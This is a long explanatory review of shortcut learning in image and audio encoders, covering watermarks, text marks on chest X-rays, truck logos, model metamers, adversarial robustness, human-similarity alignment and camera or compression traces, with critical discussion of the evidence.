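Even an exact sum may reveal little about what a model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* by training networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three training sets. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had one, and the third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first set used the watermark. Their AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test pictures where the watermark was equally common in both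 classes.

The researchers then produced heatmaps with two versions of LRP and three other methods. All five methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, even for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or merely common in training explained at most 3%.

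This experiment tested LRP on classifiers, not BiLRP on encoders, but BiLRP combines LRP results and may highlight sharp-edged text for the same reason. One observation by Kauffmann and colleagues suggests that BiLRP does more than find edges. For the same pair of garbage trucks, it highlighted a printed logo with CLIP as the encoder, but the trucks themselves with SimCLR or Barlow Twins. Still, it is safer to treat a heatmap as a hypothesis and test it by changing the picture, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari.

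### Labels on chest X-rays

PubMedCLIP is CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues used it to recreate conditions at the start of the pandemic, when few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available. They combined 2,597 older X-rays without COVID from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a GitHub collection, 342 of which showed COVID cases. They trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations of these images and tested it on 140 X-rays from other patients, half of them with COVID.

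The classifier was 88.6% accurate. It made no mistakes on the NIH images, but its accuracy on the GitHub images, averaged over the two classes, was only 75.2%. It wrongly reported COVID in 10 of the 25 GitHub images without it. That is a rate of 40%, though with so few images the true rate could plausibly be from about 23% to 59%. The overall false positive rate was only 14% because the NIH images added 45 easy negatives.

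BiLRP attributed the similarity between COVID images to text and other marks printed on them. LRP heatmaps of the classifier also highlighted such marks, including some in the upper right corner that counted as evidence against COVID. This may explain the false alarms. About 94% of the negative training images came from the NIH, and the GitHub negatives had different marks, so the classifier had little training data linking those marks to the absence of COVID.

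However, every COVID image came from GitHub, so the source of an image was almost enough to predict the diagnosis. The classifier could have used any difference between the sources, including invisible traces of the equipment. Kauffmann and colleagues did not report erasing the marks to see whether the predictions changed, or testing a supervised encoder on the same images. The failure on GitHub images is clear, but the evidence that text caused it is mostly heatmaps.

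In *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, the Berlin institute BIFOLD, where several of the researchers work, says the sensitivity to text comes from the original CLIP. Other kinds of network have related problems with X-rays. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), which looks for Clever Hans effects in clinical speech recordings, cites an experiment in which certain networks detected COVID just as well when the lungs were covered. It adds that systematic audits of clinical speech data are still rare.

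In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a vision transformer trained on labelled images. The network has 144 attention heads, components that gather information from different patches of the image. One head concentrated on the corner with the printed text in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they painted over the text, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in those images.

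Disabling the head in a diagnostic classifier changed 5% of the predictions, but no more often for the affected images than for the others. Disabling three such heads changed 10%, again with no difference between the groups. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads also carry the information about the text. But the result would be the same if the classifier hardly used the text, so attention to a label is not enough to show that the classifier relies on it.

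Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a classifier can detect the drain instead of the condition. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on MedCLIP, an image-text model for X-rays. The final probe had an AUROC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without. They cite an earlier network, trained on labels from the same collection, that scored 0.940 and 0.770. MedCLIP had the smaller gap, but errors in the drain annotations make the comparison less certain. Three of five images the researchers inspected showed a drain despite being marked as having none.

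### A logo on every truck

The truck experiment gives stronger evidence because Kauffmann and colleagues changed only the suspected cue. They took eight ImageNet classes of truck, with 50 test photographs each, and trained a linear classifier on each encoder. Some garbage truck photographs have a printed logo in the lower left corner. The researchers pasted a similar logo onto all 400 test photographs and measured the accuracy again. The table also includes their fish experiment results. All the encoders have the same network design.

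| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, or 18 photographs, while the others lost at most 0.6 points. With the logo present, 55.1% of CLIP's errors were other vehicles misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. The preprint's supplementary text gives accuracies for the unaltered trucks that are 1.6 to 2.9 points higher than those in its table, though the encoders rank in the same order.

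Text is useful to CLIP because words in a picture often help identify the right caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, the two self-supervised encoders, passed this test but had more trouble with people.

### People holding fish

Many photographs of fish show an angler holding up a catch. Kauffmann and colleagues trained classifiers for 16 ImageNet classes of fish. In the examples they examined, BiLRP highlighted the person rather than the fish for all three encoders trained without class labels. It highlighted mainly the face for CLIP and the body for SimCLR and Barlow Twins. For the supervised encoder, the heatmaps of the classifier's decisions were mostly on the fish.

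To measure the effect, the researchers used an object detector to select the test photographs that contained people. They gave less weight to classes with many such photographs, so that a person in the photograph was no longer a good clue to the species. On this subset, Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points and SimCLR 3.6, compared with 2.0 for the supervised encoder. More than 70% of the errors with SimCLR and Barlow Twins were predictions of one of the six classes in which people are most common, such as tench and sturgeon, compared with 55.4% for the supervised encoder.

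This comparison is weaker than the one with trucks because the subset contains different photographs, which may be harder for other reasons. Accuracy also fell on the photographs without people. A classifier that uses people as a cue might well do worse there, but the supervised encoder dropped the most, by 4.3 points, and it seemed to rely on people least. Only Barlow Twins did much worse on photographs with people than on those without. SimCLR lost about as much on both, so the pattern of its errors is better evidence in its case.

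### Why cropping favours the centre

SimCLR and Barlow Twins benefit most from features that appear in both crops of a photograph. Features at the centre appear in both much more often than features at the edge. A square crop that covers at least a quarter of a square photograph always includes the centre point. But if a logo in a corner spans a tenth of the photograph's width and height, a randomly placed square crop with half the photograph's area includes part of the logo only about 12% of the time. Two such crops both include part of it about 1% of the time. Kauffmann and colleagues likewise suggest that SimCLR and Barlow Twins ignored the truck logo because it was so far from the centre.

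Photographers usually put their subject in the middle. *Corner Cases* (2025) describes this bias in ImageNet and cites a study that found it even in ObjectNet. *Context Autoencoder for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) notes that most random crops of an ImageNet picture therefore contain part of the central object, and that the few without it act as noise in training. The same paper found that MoCo v3 tends to attend to the object even in test pictures where it is off-centre, so the encoder seems to learn what kinds of things appear at the centre rather than simply favouring the centre.

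In an angler's photograph, the person and the fish may both be near the centre. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the features of the person are enough to match the crops. The person is usually larger, so more crops contain part of the body, and clothing helps tell one photograph from another. Feature suppression could then leave the fish badly represented. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by retraining the encoders with different crops.

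*Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) replaced random crops of a scene with crops chosen around objects, which improved the encoder's results on classification, object detection and segmentation. This might not help much with photos of anglers, since a crop around the fish would often include the person holding it.

### Is the method or the data to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that Clever Hans effects in unsupervised models come less from the data than from the training method. Their best evidence is the comparison of SimCLR and Barlow Twins with the supervised encoder, since all three learned from ImageNet photographs and share the same network design. But the supervised encoder also learned from labels for these same fish and truck classes, so its training directly rewarded representing the fish. The comparison shows that such labels help, but isolating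 the effect of cropping would require another self-supervised method trained on the same photographs.

CLIP is harder to interpret because it differs from the other encoders in both its training images and its training task. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that image-text models represent images in similar ways whatever their training data or network design, which offers some support for the importance of the task. This makes it more likely that other image-text models share CLIP's sensitivity to text, but similar representations need not contain the same shortcuts.

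The training data also appears to matter. Purushwalkam and Gupta used the same method to train one encoder on whole scenes and another on cut-out objects. The encoder trained on cut-outs did better on test images that were also cut-outs. To check that this match was not the only reason, they also tested both encoders on whole photographs containing either a table or a chair, but not both. The encoder trained on cut-outs still scored slightly higher, with 74.9 against 73.6.

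Centre bias may not depend on matching crops. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) examines a similar bias in CLIP models, which learn from captions instead. It also traces part of the centre bias in human vision to how photographers compose their pictures.

The labelled data used for the final classifier also matter. ImageNet's labelled photographs contain the links between people and certain species of fish and between logos and garbage trucks. Kauffmann and colleagues note that earlier work found supervised networks relying on garbage truck logos. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than theirs, that the training method strongly affects which features stand out in a representation, but the data determine which features are available and whether they are misleading.

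A better test would vary the data and keep the method the same. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) has a suitable design, training DINO encoders of the same size on different selections from one image collection. One selection keeps 50.3% of the images and another only 1.3%, mostly documents, charts and tables. The paper uses these encoders to study how closely vision models align with language. Pasting logos onto test images could also show whether an encoder trained on documents becomes sensitive to logos without ever learning from a caption.

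### Removing the offending features

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by removing some of its feature maps. A feature map records how strongly one filter in the network responds at each place in the image. In an early layer, they identified the maps that responded most strongly to text, removed different numbers of them and remeasured CLIP's accuracy on trucks.

| Feature maps removed | Trucks | Trucks with logo |
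|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Removing five or ten maps almost eliminated the logo's effect without lowering accuracy on the original photographs. Removing 20 evidently also destroyed useful information. Repairing the encoder this way can benefit every system built on it, whereas correcting a classifier helps only that classifier. But developers have to know which cue to remove, and a system that reads street signs would need the text features. The researchers did not report a similar repair for the X-ray or fish classifiers. Removing features of people would not fix the fish classifier if the encoder had never learned the fish's features properly.

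The same study also tests industrial inspection, where its main detector compares the pixels of a product photograph with those of photographs of flawless products, without using a self-supervised encoder. When the researchers switched to a smoother method of shrinking the photographs, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, because it had relied partly on fine-grained noise that the new method removed. Blurring all the images before training and testing prevented almost all of the loss in overall performance.

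*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) concludes that neither larger models nor self-supervised training solves the Clever Hans problem by itself. Bender, Kunz and colleagues give an example with DINOv3 in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), where they examined a linear probe that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs. Klaus-Robert Müller co-wrote both this study and the one by Kauffmann and colleagues, so it is not an independent check.

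Their method tests cues by changing them instead of relying on heatmaps alone. It starts from a list of 6,144 visual features that another model learned from CLIP's representations. For each promising feature, a program generates an edited photograph in which that feature is stronger or weaker and checks whether the probe's answer changes. Edits to railway tracks changed the answer in 40 verified cases, and graffiti was another misleading cue. The edited pictures also showed that "tracks" was an imprecise name for the feature, which was a central view along a track receding into the distance.

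A person then marks the misleading features, and the classifier trains further using the edited photographs. One round of this for the track feature raised average accuracy across the combinations of car type and track view from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the error. The training did not change the DINOv3 encoder, so any other classifier built on it would need its own check.

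## Noise that a model treats as a real object or word

Unlike pasting a logo onto a photograph, the test in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) does not require anyone to suspect a particular flaw first. The researchers took a real photograph or recording and searched for a different input that produces the same activations, the numbers a network computes at an intermediate stage. For the later stages of most networks, the search produced inputs that looked or sounded like noise. People could not recognise them, but the network's output was nearly the same as for the original photograph or word.

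The word "metamer" comes from research on colour vision. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because they stimulate the eye in the same way, and such pairs show which differences the eye discards. Model metamers are different inputs that a network responds to in the same way, so they show which differences the network discards. The method goes back to a 2019 paper, *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*.

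### Building a metamer

The researchers first recorded the activations *A* of a real image at a chosen stage. They then took an image of white noise, computed its activations *A*′ at the same stage and changed the pixels slightly to reduce

‖*A* − *A*′‖ / ‖*A*‖.

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If *A* is (3, 4) and *A*′ is (3, 3.5), the difference has length 0.5 and *A* has length 5, so the result is 0.1. The program adjusted the input over 24,000 steps, halving the maximum step size after every 3,000, while the network's weights stayed fixed. For sounds, it adjusted a noise waveform in the same way. Starting from noise avoided steering the result towards any particular object or word.

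In the networks studied, each stage receives only the output of earlier stages. Two inputs that produce the same output at one stage therefore produce the same output at every later stage, including the final answer, though their outputs may differ at earlier stages.

Metamers are to be expected. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, while the representation from ResNet-50, a common vision network, contains 2,048, so many different pictures must share nearly the same representation. A recogniser also needs some invariance. This is a problem only when the network maps together pictures that people would not group together.

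The search only approximates a match, and a poor match would make the test meaningless. Feather and colleagues therefore measured the match in three ways: two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = 10 log₁₀ [ Σ*A*² / Σ(*A* − *A*′)² ].

In the example above, this is 20 decibels. A metamer had to match its original better than chance on all three measures, with chance estimated from a million random pairs of training examples. The network also had to give both the same label. For the self-supervised encoders, a linear probe supplied the labels. The remaining differences in how well metamers matched their originals did not predict how recognisable the metamers were.

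### What a failure to recognise one shows

Participants named the object or word instead of judging whether two stimuli were identical. Requiring a metamer to be indistinguishable from its original would be too strict, because people can tell two pictures apart by details unrelated to the object.

A photograph and its metamer produce nearly the same response at a given stage of the network. If that stage discarded only what human recognition discards, people would give both images the same name. If people recognise the photograph but not the metamer, the stage has discarded information that they use, so the network has an invariance that people lack.

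Passing the test proves much less. A program that copied its input unchanged would pass, because its only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself, but it would recognise nothing. Failing the test shows only that the representation in question is not enough to explain how people recognise things. The brain may still have that representation.

### The experiments with people

The image experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bears, chairs and ovens. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and clicked one of 16 icons, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people recognised 88.8% of ordinary photographs, and the online participants did at least as well.

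Five of the networks were trained on ImageNet's labels. People easily recognised their early-stage metamers, which resembled the originals, but recognition declined through the network and was near chance at the last stages. People's wrong answers for late metamers had no reliable pattern. They did not regularly mistake bears for dogs, for instance. Five more networks, trained on larger datasets, had the same problem. Two of them were versions of CLIP, so learning from captions did not prevent it.

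Learning without labels didn't solve the problem either. The researchers compared four self-supervised vision encoders (SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and IPCL) with supervised networks of the same design. Some of the self-supervised encoders had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition again approached chance at the final stage. BYOL doesn't train by pushing different images apart, so that can't be the sole cause.

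Cropping or recolouring a picture of a bear does not turn it into static, so these encoders must have learned invariances beyond those that augmentation was meant to produce.

Feather and colleagues' sound experiments were narrower, covering two designs of audio network, both trained with labels to recognise words. Each network first converts a recording into a cochleagram, a picture of the sound modelled on the inner ear. Listeners heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possibilities. They recognised far fewer words when the clips were metamers from late stages, most of which sounded like noise. The problem therefore occurs in audio as well as vision, but these experiments did not test whether it affects self-supervised audio encoders.

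### The encoders that remain untested

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a metamer test with human listeners for wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or any other self-supervised audio encoder. Researchers have compared such encoders with listeners in other ways, for example with synthetic sounds between "l" and "r". The results for word recognisers may not carry over, because recognising words doesn't require keeping information about the speaker's voice, while predicting hidden stretches of sound may. An encoder trained to make such predictions could therefore have fewer invariances than a word recogniser, or only different ones.

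There also appears to be no such test of a DINO-type vision model. The closest evidence concerns DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. *Align & Invert* (2025) compared DINOv2's patch features for 100 ImageNet photographs before and after the photographs were blurred or reduced in resolution. The features stayed similar even when the visible damage was severe. People can also recognise many blurred photographs, so they may partly share this invariance.

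*Readout Representation* (2025) reconstructed pictures from the features of the largest DINOv2 model. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) found that pictures were easier to reconstruct from the features of self-supervised encoders than from those of networks trained on labels. This is probably because training on labels removes details irrelevant to those labels. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) feeds DINOv2 features to an image generator to study how people understand scenes.

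All these methods use a prior, a component that favours natural-looking pictures. Feather and colleagues deliberately left one out. If a picture of a bear and a patch of static match the same features, a method with a prior will tend to return the bear. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the features retain enough information to find a plausible picture with the prior's help, but it doesn't rule out an unrecognisable image that matches them equally well.

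### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The other networks could not recognise most metamers from the late stages of standard and self-supervised ResNet-50 models. Across all the stages tested, metamers that other networks recognised tended to be recognisable to people too, with a correlation of at least 0.86 for both images and sounds. Much of the gap between people and networks therefore comes from invariances specific to a single network.

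If so, a picture that has to match several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by cycling through four networks and adjusting the picture for ten steps on each. Even late-stage metamers became recognisable for a group of convolutional networks, which process images with small local filters, but not for a group of standard vision transformers.

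The networks in this study were all trained on labels, and the study evaluated the results with other networks and automatic image measures rather than human judges. Matching four networks also imposes more conditions on each pixel, which may bring the picture closer to the original regardless of what the networks have in common. The failure with transformers suggests that extra conditions alone are not enough.

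More recently, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, used 80 image classifiers to predict activity in two areas of the human visual cortex. They made 9,000 metamers, each of which kept the predictions of one family of networks almost unchanged. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the average difference between two unrelated photographs, the error was 0.087 within the family the metamer was made for and 0.413 in other families. Some gap was inevitable because they optimised each metamer for one family, but its size again suggests that networks only partly share their invariances. The study did not ask people to recognise the pictures.

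Metamers show that a network treats some noise as equivalent to a bear, but they don't show what proportion of the images it treats this way are noise. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may favour some metamers over others. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched instead for pictures far from the original that still produce the same response. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these pictures much more often than they recognised metamers.

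### Repairs that worked in part

An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to alter a model's answer. Adversarial training finds such a change for each training picture and teaches the network to give the right label anyway. Feather and colleagues found that this training made the metamers of every vision network they tested easier for people to recognise. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect.

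People still recognized late-stage metamers less well than natural photographs. The task also overstates how recognizable the metamers are, because people can often choose correctly among 16 options even when a picture is badly distorted.

Adversarial training also helped the audio networks, and it worked better when it altered the cochleagram than when it altered the waveform. Feather told MIT News in 2023 that "we don't really know why it has that effect". But other networks recognised metamers from the adversarially trained networks more often, so the training seems to remove some of the invariances that a network doesn't share with others.

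Changing the network's design also helped. Many vision networks shrink an image internally by keeping only some of the values. If the image isn't blurred first, fine patterns turn into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. Blurring before each reduction made metamers from the intermediate stages of AlexNet, an older vision network, much more recognisable, but hardly improved those from the final stages.

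Texture bias alone can't explain the failure. Vision networks often rely on texture where people rely on shape. Stylized ImageNet counters this by repainting photographs in the style of paintings, so that texture no longer indicates the object. But two networks trained on these pictures had metamers just as unrecognisable as those of ordinary networks.

Making the search prefer smooth pictures improved recognition for AlexNet, but less than adversarial training did. This preference changes the test but not the network, which still gives the same output for the noisy version.

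The networks that Feather and colleagues improved with adversarial training were all trained with labels. Adversarial training can also be done without labels, for example by training on the changes to the input that most increase the contrastive loss, but its effect on the metamers of self-supervised encoders is still an open question.

### Metamers and adversarial examples are different failures

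An adversarial example seems the same as its original to a person, but the model responds to the two differently. An unrecognisable metamer produces the same response in the model as its original, but a person perceives the two as different. A model can therefore have one problem without the other.

Across 26 vision networks, those that resisted adversarial attacks better also had more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.73), but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant, though a moderate relationship could have gone undetected with so few networks.

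A comparison of two altered versions of AlexNet is more convincing. One had the blurring that reduces aliasing, and the other began with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex, with noise added to their responses during training. The two versions resisted attacks equally well, and both did better than ordinary AlexNet. The blurred version's metamers were far more recognisable than the other's, so resistance to attack can't explain the difference.

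### Are self-supervised encoders easier to attack?

The metamer results do not settle this question, because the two failures differ. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised encoders with one supervised network, all ResNet-50s. Some attacks computed a separate change for each picture, and others used one change for the whole dataset. The table gives average results with the encoders frozen. The last three columns show the percentage of the original score lost under attack. Segmentation means assigning each pixel to an object or the background, and detection here means finding people in photographs.

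| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Loss, ImageNet | Loss, segmentation | Loss, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 40.5 | 46% | 74% | 79% |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 38.9 | 48% | 75% | 80% |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 37.0 | 48% | 74% | 84% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 36.5 | 49% | 73% | 75% |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 32.1 | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| DINO | 75.3 | 34.2 | 55% | 76% | 75% |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 34.5 | 55% | 78% | 79% |
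| SwAV | 75.3 | 32.6 | 57% | 75% | 76% |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust than supervised ones in classification. Their figures support this for most of the encoders, but DINO lost the same share of its accuracy as the supervised network, and SwAV lost slightly more. SimCLR lost a smaller share, but it started from a lower accuracy and ended below the supervised network. The other encoders' advantage largely disappeared in segmentation and detection. It also narrowed when the researchers fine-tuned the encoders instead of freezing them.

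Other choices mattered more than the absence of labels. The first version of MoCo lost 71% of its ImageNet accuracy, compared with 46% for the third. Replacing ResNet-50 with a large vision transformer reduced DINO's accuracy loss from 55% to 42%, but MoCo v3's loss rose to 61% with a transformer about the size of ResNet-50. DINOv2 and MAE were not consistently strong or weak. The study included only one supervised network, so it can't establish a general difference between supervised and self-supervised training, but it does show that self-supervision doesn't reliably prevent such losses.

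### Does it matter if such inputs never occur?

Making a late-stage metamer takes thousands of steps, each guided by the network's weights, so no camera will produce one by accident. One could therefore object that metamers are irrelevant to how an encoder performs on the photographs and recordings it is used on.

Some evidence supports this objection. Feather and colleagues compared how recognisable each network's metamers were with its accuracy on two sets of unusual pictures, including line drawings and photographs with added fog or blur. The correlations were −0.16 and −0.17, neither significant. Networks with more recognisable metamers were thus no more accurate on damaged or unfamiliar images.

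Networks can also match human responses to ordinary stimuli at the same stages where their metamers fail. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) found that convolutional networks matched human behaviour best in their final layer. *MAME* (2026), which uses people's responses to guide a search for metamers, found good agreement on high-level features and a mismatch in low-level processing, almost the reverse of the pattern in Feather and colleagues' study. Training constrains a network mainly on inputs like its training data, and many networks that agree on those inputs can differ greatly on others.

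Still, some systems produce unnatural inputs because they adjust an image or a sound until a network gives the desired output. Feather and colleagues mention programs that use models to clean up noisy signals. If such a program changes a recording until an encoder's representation matches that of clear speech, the result could match without sounding like clear speech to any listener. Anyone with access to an encoder's weights could also build such inputs on purpose. The risk from metamers therefore depends on whether a person or program is optimizing inputs against the encoder. For a classifier that only receives photographs from a camera, metamers are better evidence of what the representation leaves out than of how often the classifier will be wrong.

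People might also have private invariances, in which case the noise would not show a difference between people and machines. Nobody can rule this out directly, because building a metamer for a person would require detailed access to that person's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design removed many of the private invariances in networks, so a recognition system does not need them. This is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that people have none.

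They also suggest that the brain may not discard information as these networks do. It could represent a word and the speaker's voice along separate directions, so that a listener can recognise the word and still perceive the voice. Training on several tasks at once might encourage networks to do the same.

### Teaching encoders human similarity judgements

Metamers are inputs that people never encounter, but researchers have also studied whether encoders group ordinary pictures by similarity as people do. They usually show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. For an encoder, they find the two pictures with the most similar representations and count the third as its answer. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time.

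*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger ImageNet models classified pictures more accurately but did not consistently match human similarity judgements better. The training objective affected this match more than the network's size or design did.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) argue that encoders capture fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, better than broad ones. In one supervised network, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds, whereas people would group lizards with other animals. They tried to correct this mismatch.

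AligNet begins with a teacher model, which applies a linear transformation to the representations of SigLIP, an image-text model. The transformation is trained to predict people's odd-one-out choices for pictures of 1,854 objects. The teacher agreed with people 61.7% of the time on test data, where disagreement among people limits any model to about 66.7%. AligNet then uses the teacher's representations to group ImageNet pictures and draws sets of three, two from one group and one from another. For each set, the teacher estimates the probability that each of the three possible pairs is the most similar.

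The researchers then fine-tuned existing encoders to bring their probabilities *q* closer to the teacher's probabilities *p*, by reducing

*L* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*).

If the teacher's probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the encoder's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.20. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. A further penalty keeps the encoder's weights close to their original values so that the encoder keeps the fine distinctions it has learned.

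The study's 2024 preprint reports a test of the result against new judgements from 473 people. Alignment raised DINOv2's agreement with the majority answer on broad categories from 57.4% to 68.6%. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others only 61.9% of the time. A model can exceed that figure because it can learn the typical answer, while each person also has personal preferences. DINOv2 gained less on fine distinctions, about 8% of its original score. The aligned models' uncertainty also tended to be higher on the sets that people took longer to judge.

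The change also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons in which classifiers had only one labelled example per class. It raised every model's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models often misclassify, by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains are more relevant to everyday use than recognisable metamers are. But they depended on human judgements and on a teacher that had learned from captions, so the repaired DINOv2 is no longer purely self-supervised. Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution that human judgements vary between cultures and contain errors, so closer agreement with them is not always desirable.

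AligNet trains only on comparisons between photographs, so its loss does not directly discourage an encoder from giving a photograph of a bear and a patch of static the same representation. The aligned models are public, so others could generate metamers for DINOv2 before and after the fine-tuning and ask people to name them.

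## Traces of the camera, the file format and the hospital

Every digital photograph contains patterns that people overlook. The lens, the sensor and the camera's software all affect the pixels, and JPEG compression, which makes a file smaller by discarding fine detail, also leaves traces. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 vision encoders represent such traces. The encoders were 24 image-text models, 11 supervised models and 12 self-supervised models (versions of DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3).

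Most of these traces are invisible, unlike a printed logo. Someone looking through a dataset would not notice that most photographs of one class came from phones, or that those of another were more heavily compressed.

### Predicting the camera from a narrow border

The researchers began by recompressing, sharpening or resizing ImageNet photographs themselves. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from the frozen representation which setting they had used. The compression test used six fairly mild settings, and random guessing among them would be right 16.7% of the time. The best image-text models exceeded 80% accuracy, while the self-supervised encoders generally had the lowest accuracy.

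Researchers can't change which camera took an existing photograph, so to test for traces of the camera, Ramos and colleagues downloaded 356,459 photographs from Flickr whose files name the camera and its settings. They included at most ten per photographer per month so that a few prolific people would not dominate the collection.

But people use different cameras for different subjects. If bird photographers prefer cameras with long lenses, a classifier could recognise the bird and infer the camera from it. To prevent this, the researchers covered the central 90% of each picture, leaving a border about six pixels wide on a square picture 224 pixels wide. This reduced the encoders' accuracy on ImageNet almost to chance. The researchers also used different photographers for training and testing, so the classifier could not rely on one person's habits.

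For most image-text models, the classifier still distinguished phones from other cameras more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse with the self-supervised encoders, many of the supervised ones, and SigLIP, an image-text model. The mask may leave some clues to the content, such as a strip of blue along the top that suggests an outdoor picture, but it hides too much for object recognition to explain the result.

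Camera type also affects which photographs an encoder represents as similar. Ramos and colleagues found the ten nearest neighbours of each Flickr photograph, this time without the mask, and counted how many were taken with the same type of camera (phone or non-phone). The share was 70.1% for CLIP ViT-L/14@336, a large version of CLIP, and 54.0% for DINOv2 ViT-L/14, a self-supervised encoder of similar design. Part of each figure probably reflects differences in what people photograph with each type of camera.

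### One query and its neighbours

A trace in the representation does little harm if it hardly affects the answers people want. The researchers measured its effect on object recognition with nearest-neighbour classification. They prepared a separate set of labelled photographs for each query and varied which ones had the same compression setting as the query. For one query, the ten nearest neighbours in an image-text model with a ConvNeXt-L design (a large convolutional network) changed as follows.

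| Labelled photographs that share the query's compression setting | Neighbours of the right class |
|---|---|
| All of them | 4 of 10 |
| Only those of the right class | 8 of 10 |
| Only those of the wrong classes | 2 of 10 |

The photographs showed the same things each time, and only their compression differed. If the ten votes counted equally, eight votes for the right class would guarantee the right answer, but two would lose to any wrong class with three. This query comes from one of the most affected models, so the effect is usually smaller.

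Accuracy hardly changed in two more ordinary arrangements. In one, all the labelled photographs had the same compression setting and the query had a different one. In the other, the researchers assigned the settings at random. The first result probably occurred because a mismatch with every labelled photograph lowers all the similarities together and leaves their order much the same. Robustness tests usually create this kind of mismatch, so an encoder can pass them and still be sensitive to compression. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that arrangements in which compression follows class are extreme, but argue that they could occur for particular images in practice.

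The camera test used 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same object or scene from the same angle, with one photograph taken on a modern phone and the other on an older digital camera. Given one photograph as a query, the encoder had to find its partner among pictures of other things. Encoders consistently did worse when those other pictures came from the same type of camera as the query. One encoder fell from almost perfect to below 85%.

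Across these tests, image-text models were the most sensitive to the camera and file format, and self-supervised encoders were generally the least. Supervised models fell in between, with ConvNeXt networks closer to the image-text models. But the groups overlap. In the count of ten neighbours, SigLIP's rate was 58.6%, barely above the 58.0% for a self-supervised DINO encoder. A large supervised transformer had the lowest rate listed, 52.8%.

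### How the training data creates the sensitivity

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) argues that encoders learn these traces because the traces help predict labels and captions. For instance, captioned web photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those of plots of land. An encoder trained to match pictures with captions can therefore lower its loss by detecting traces of a long lens.

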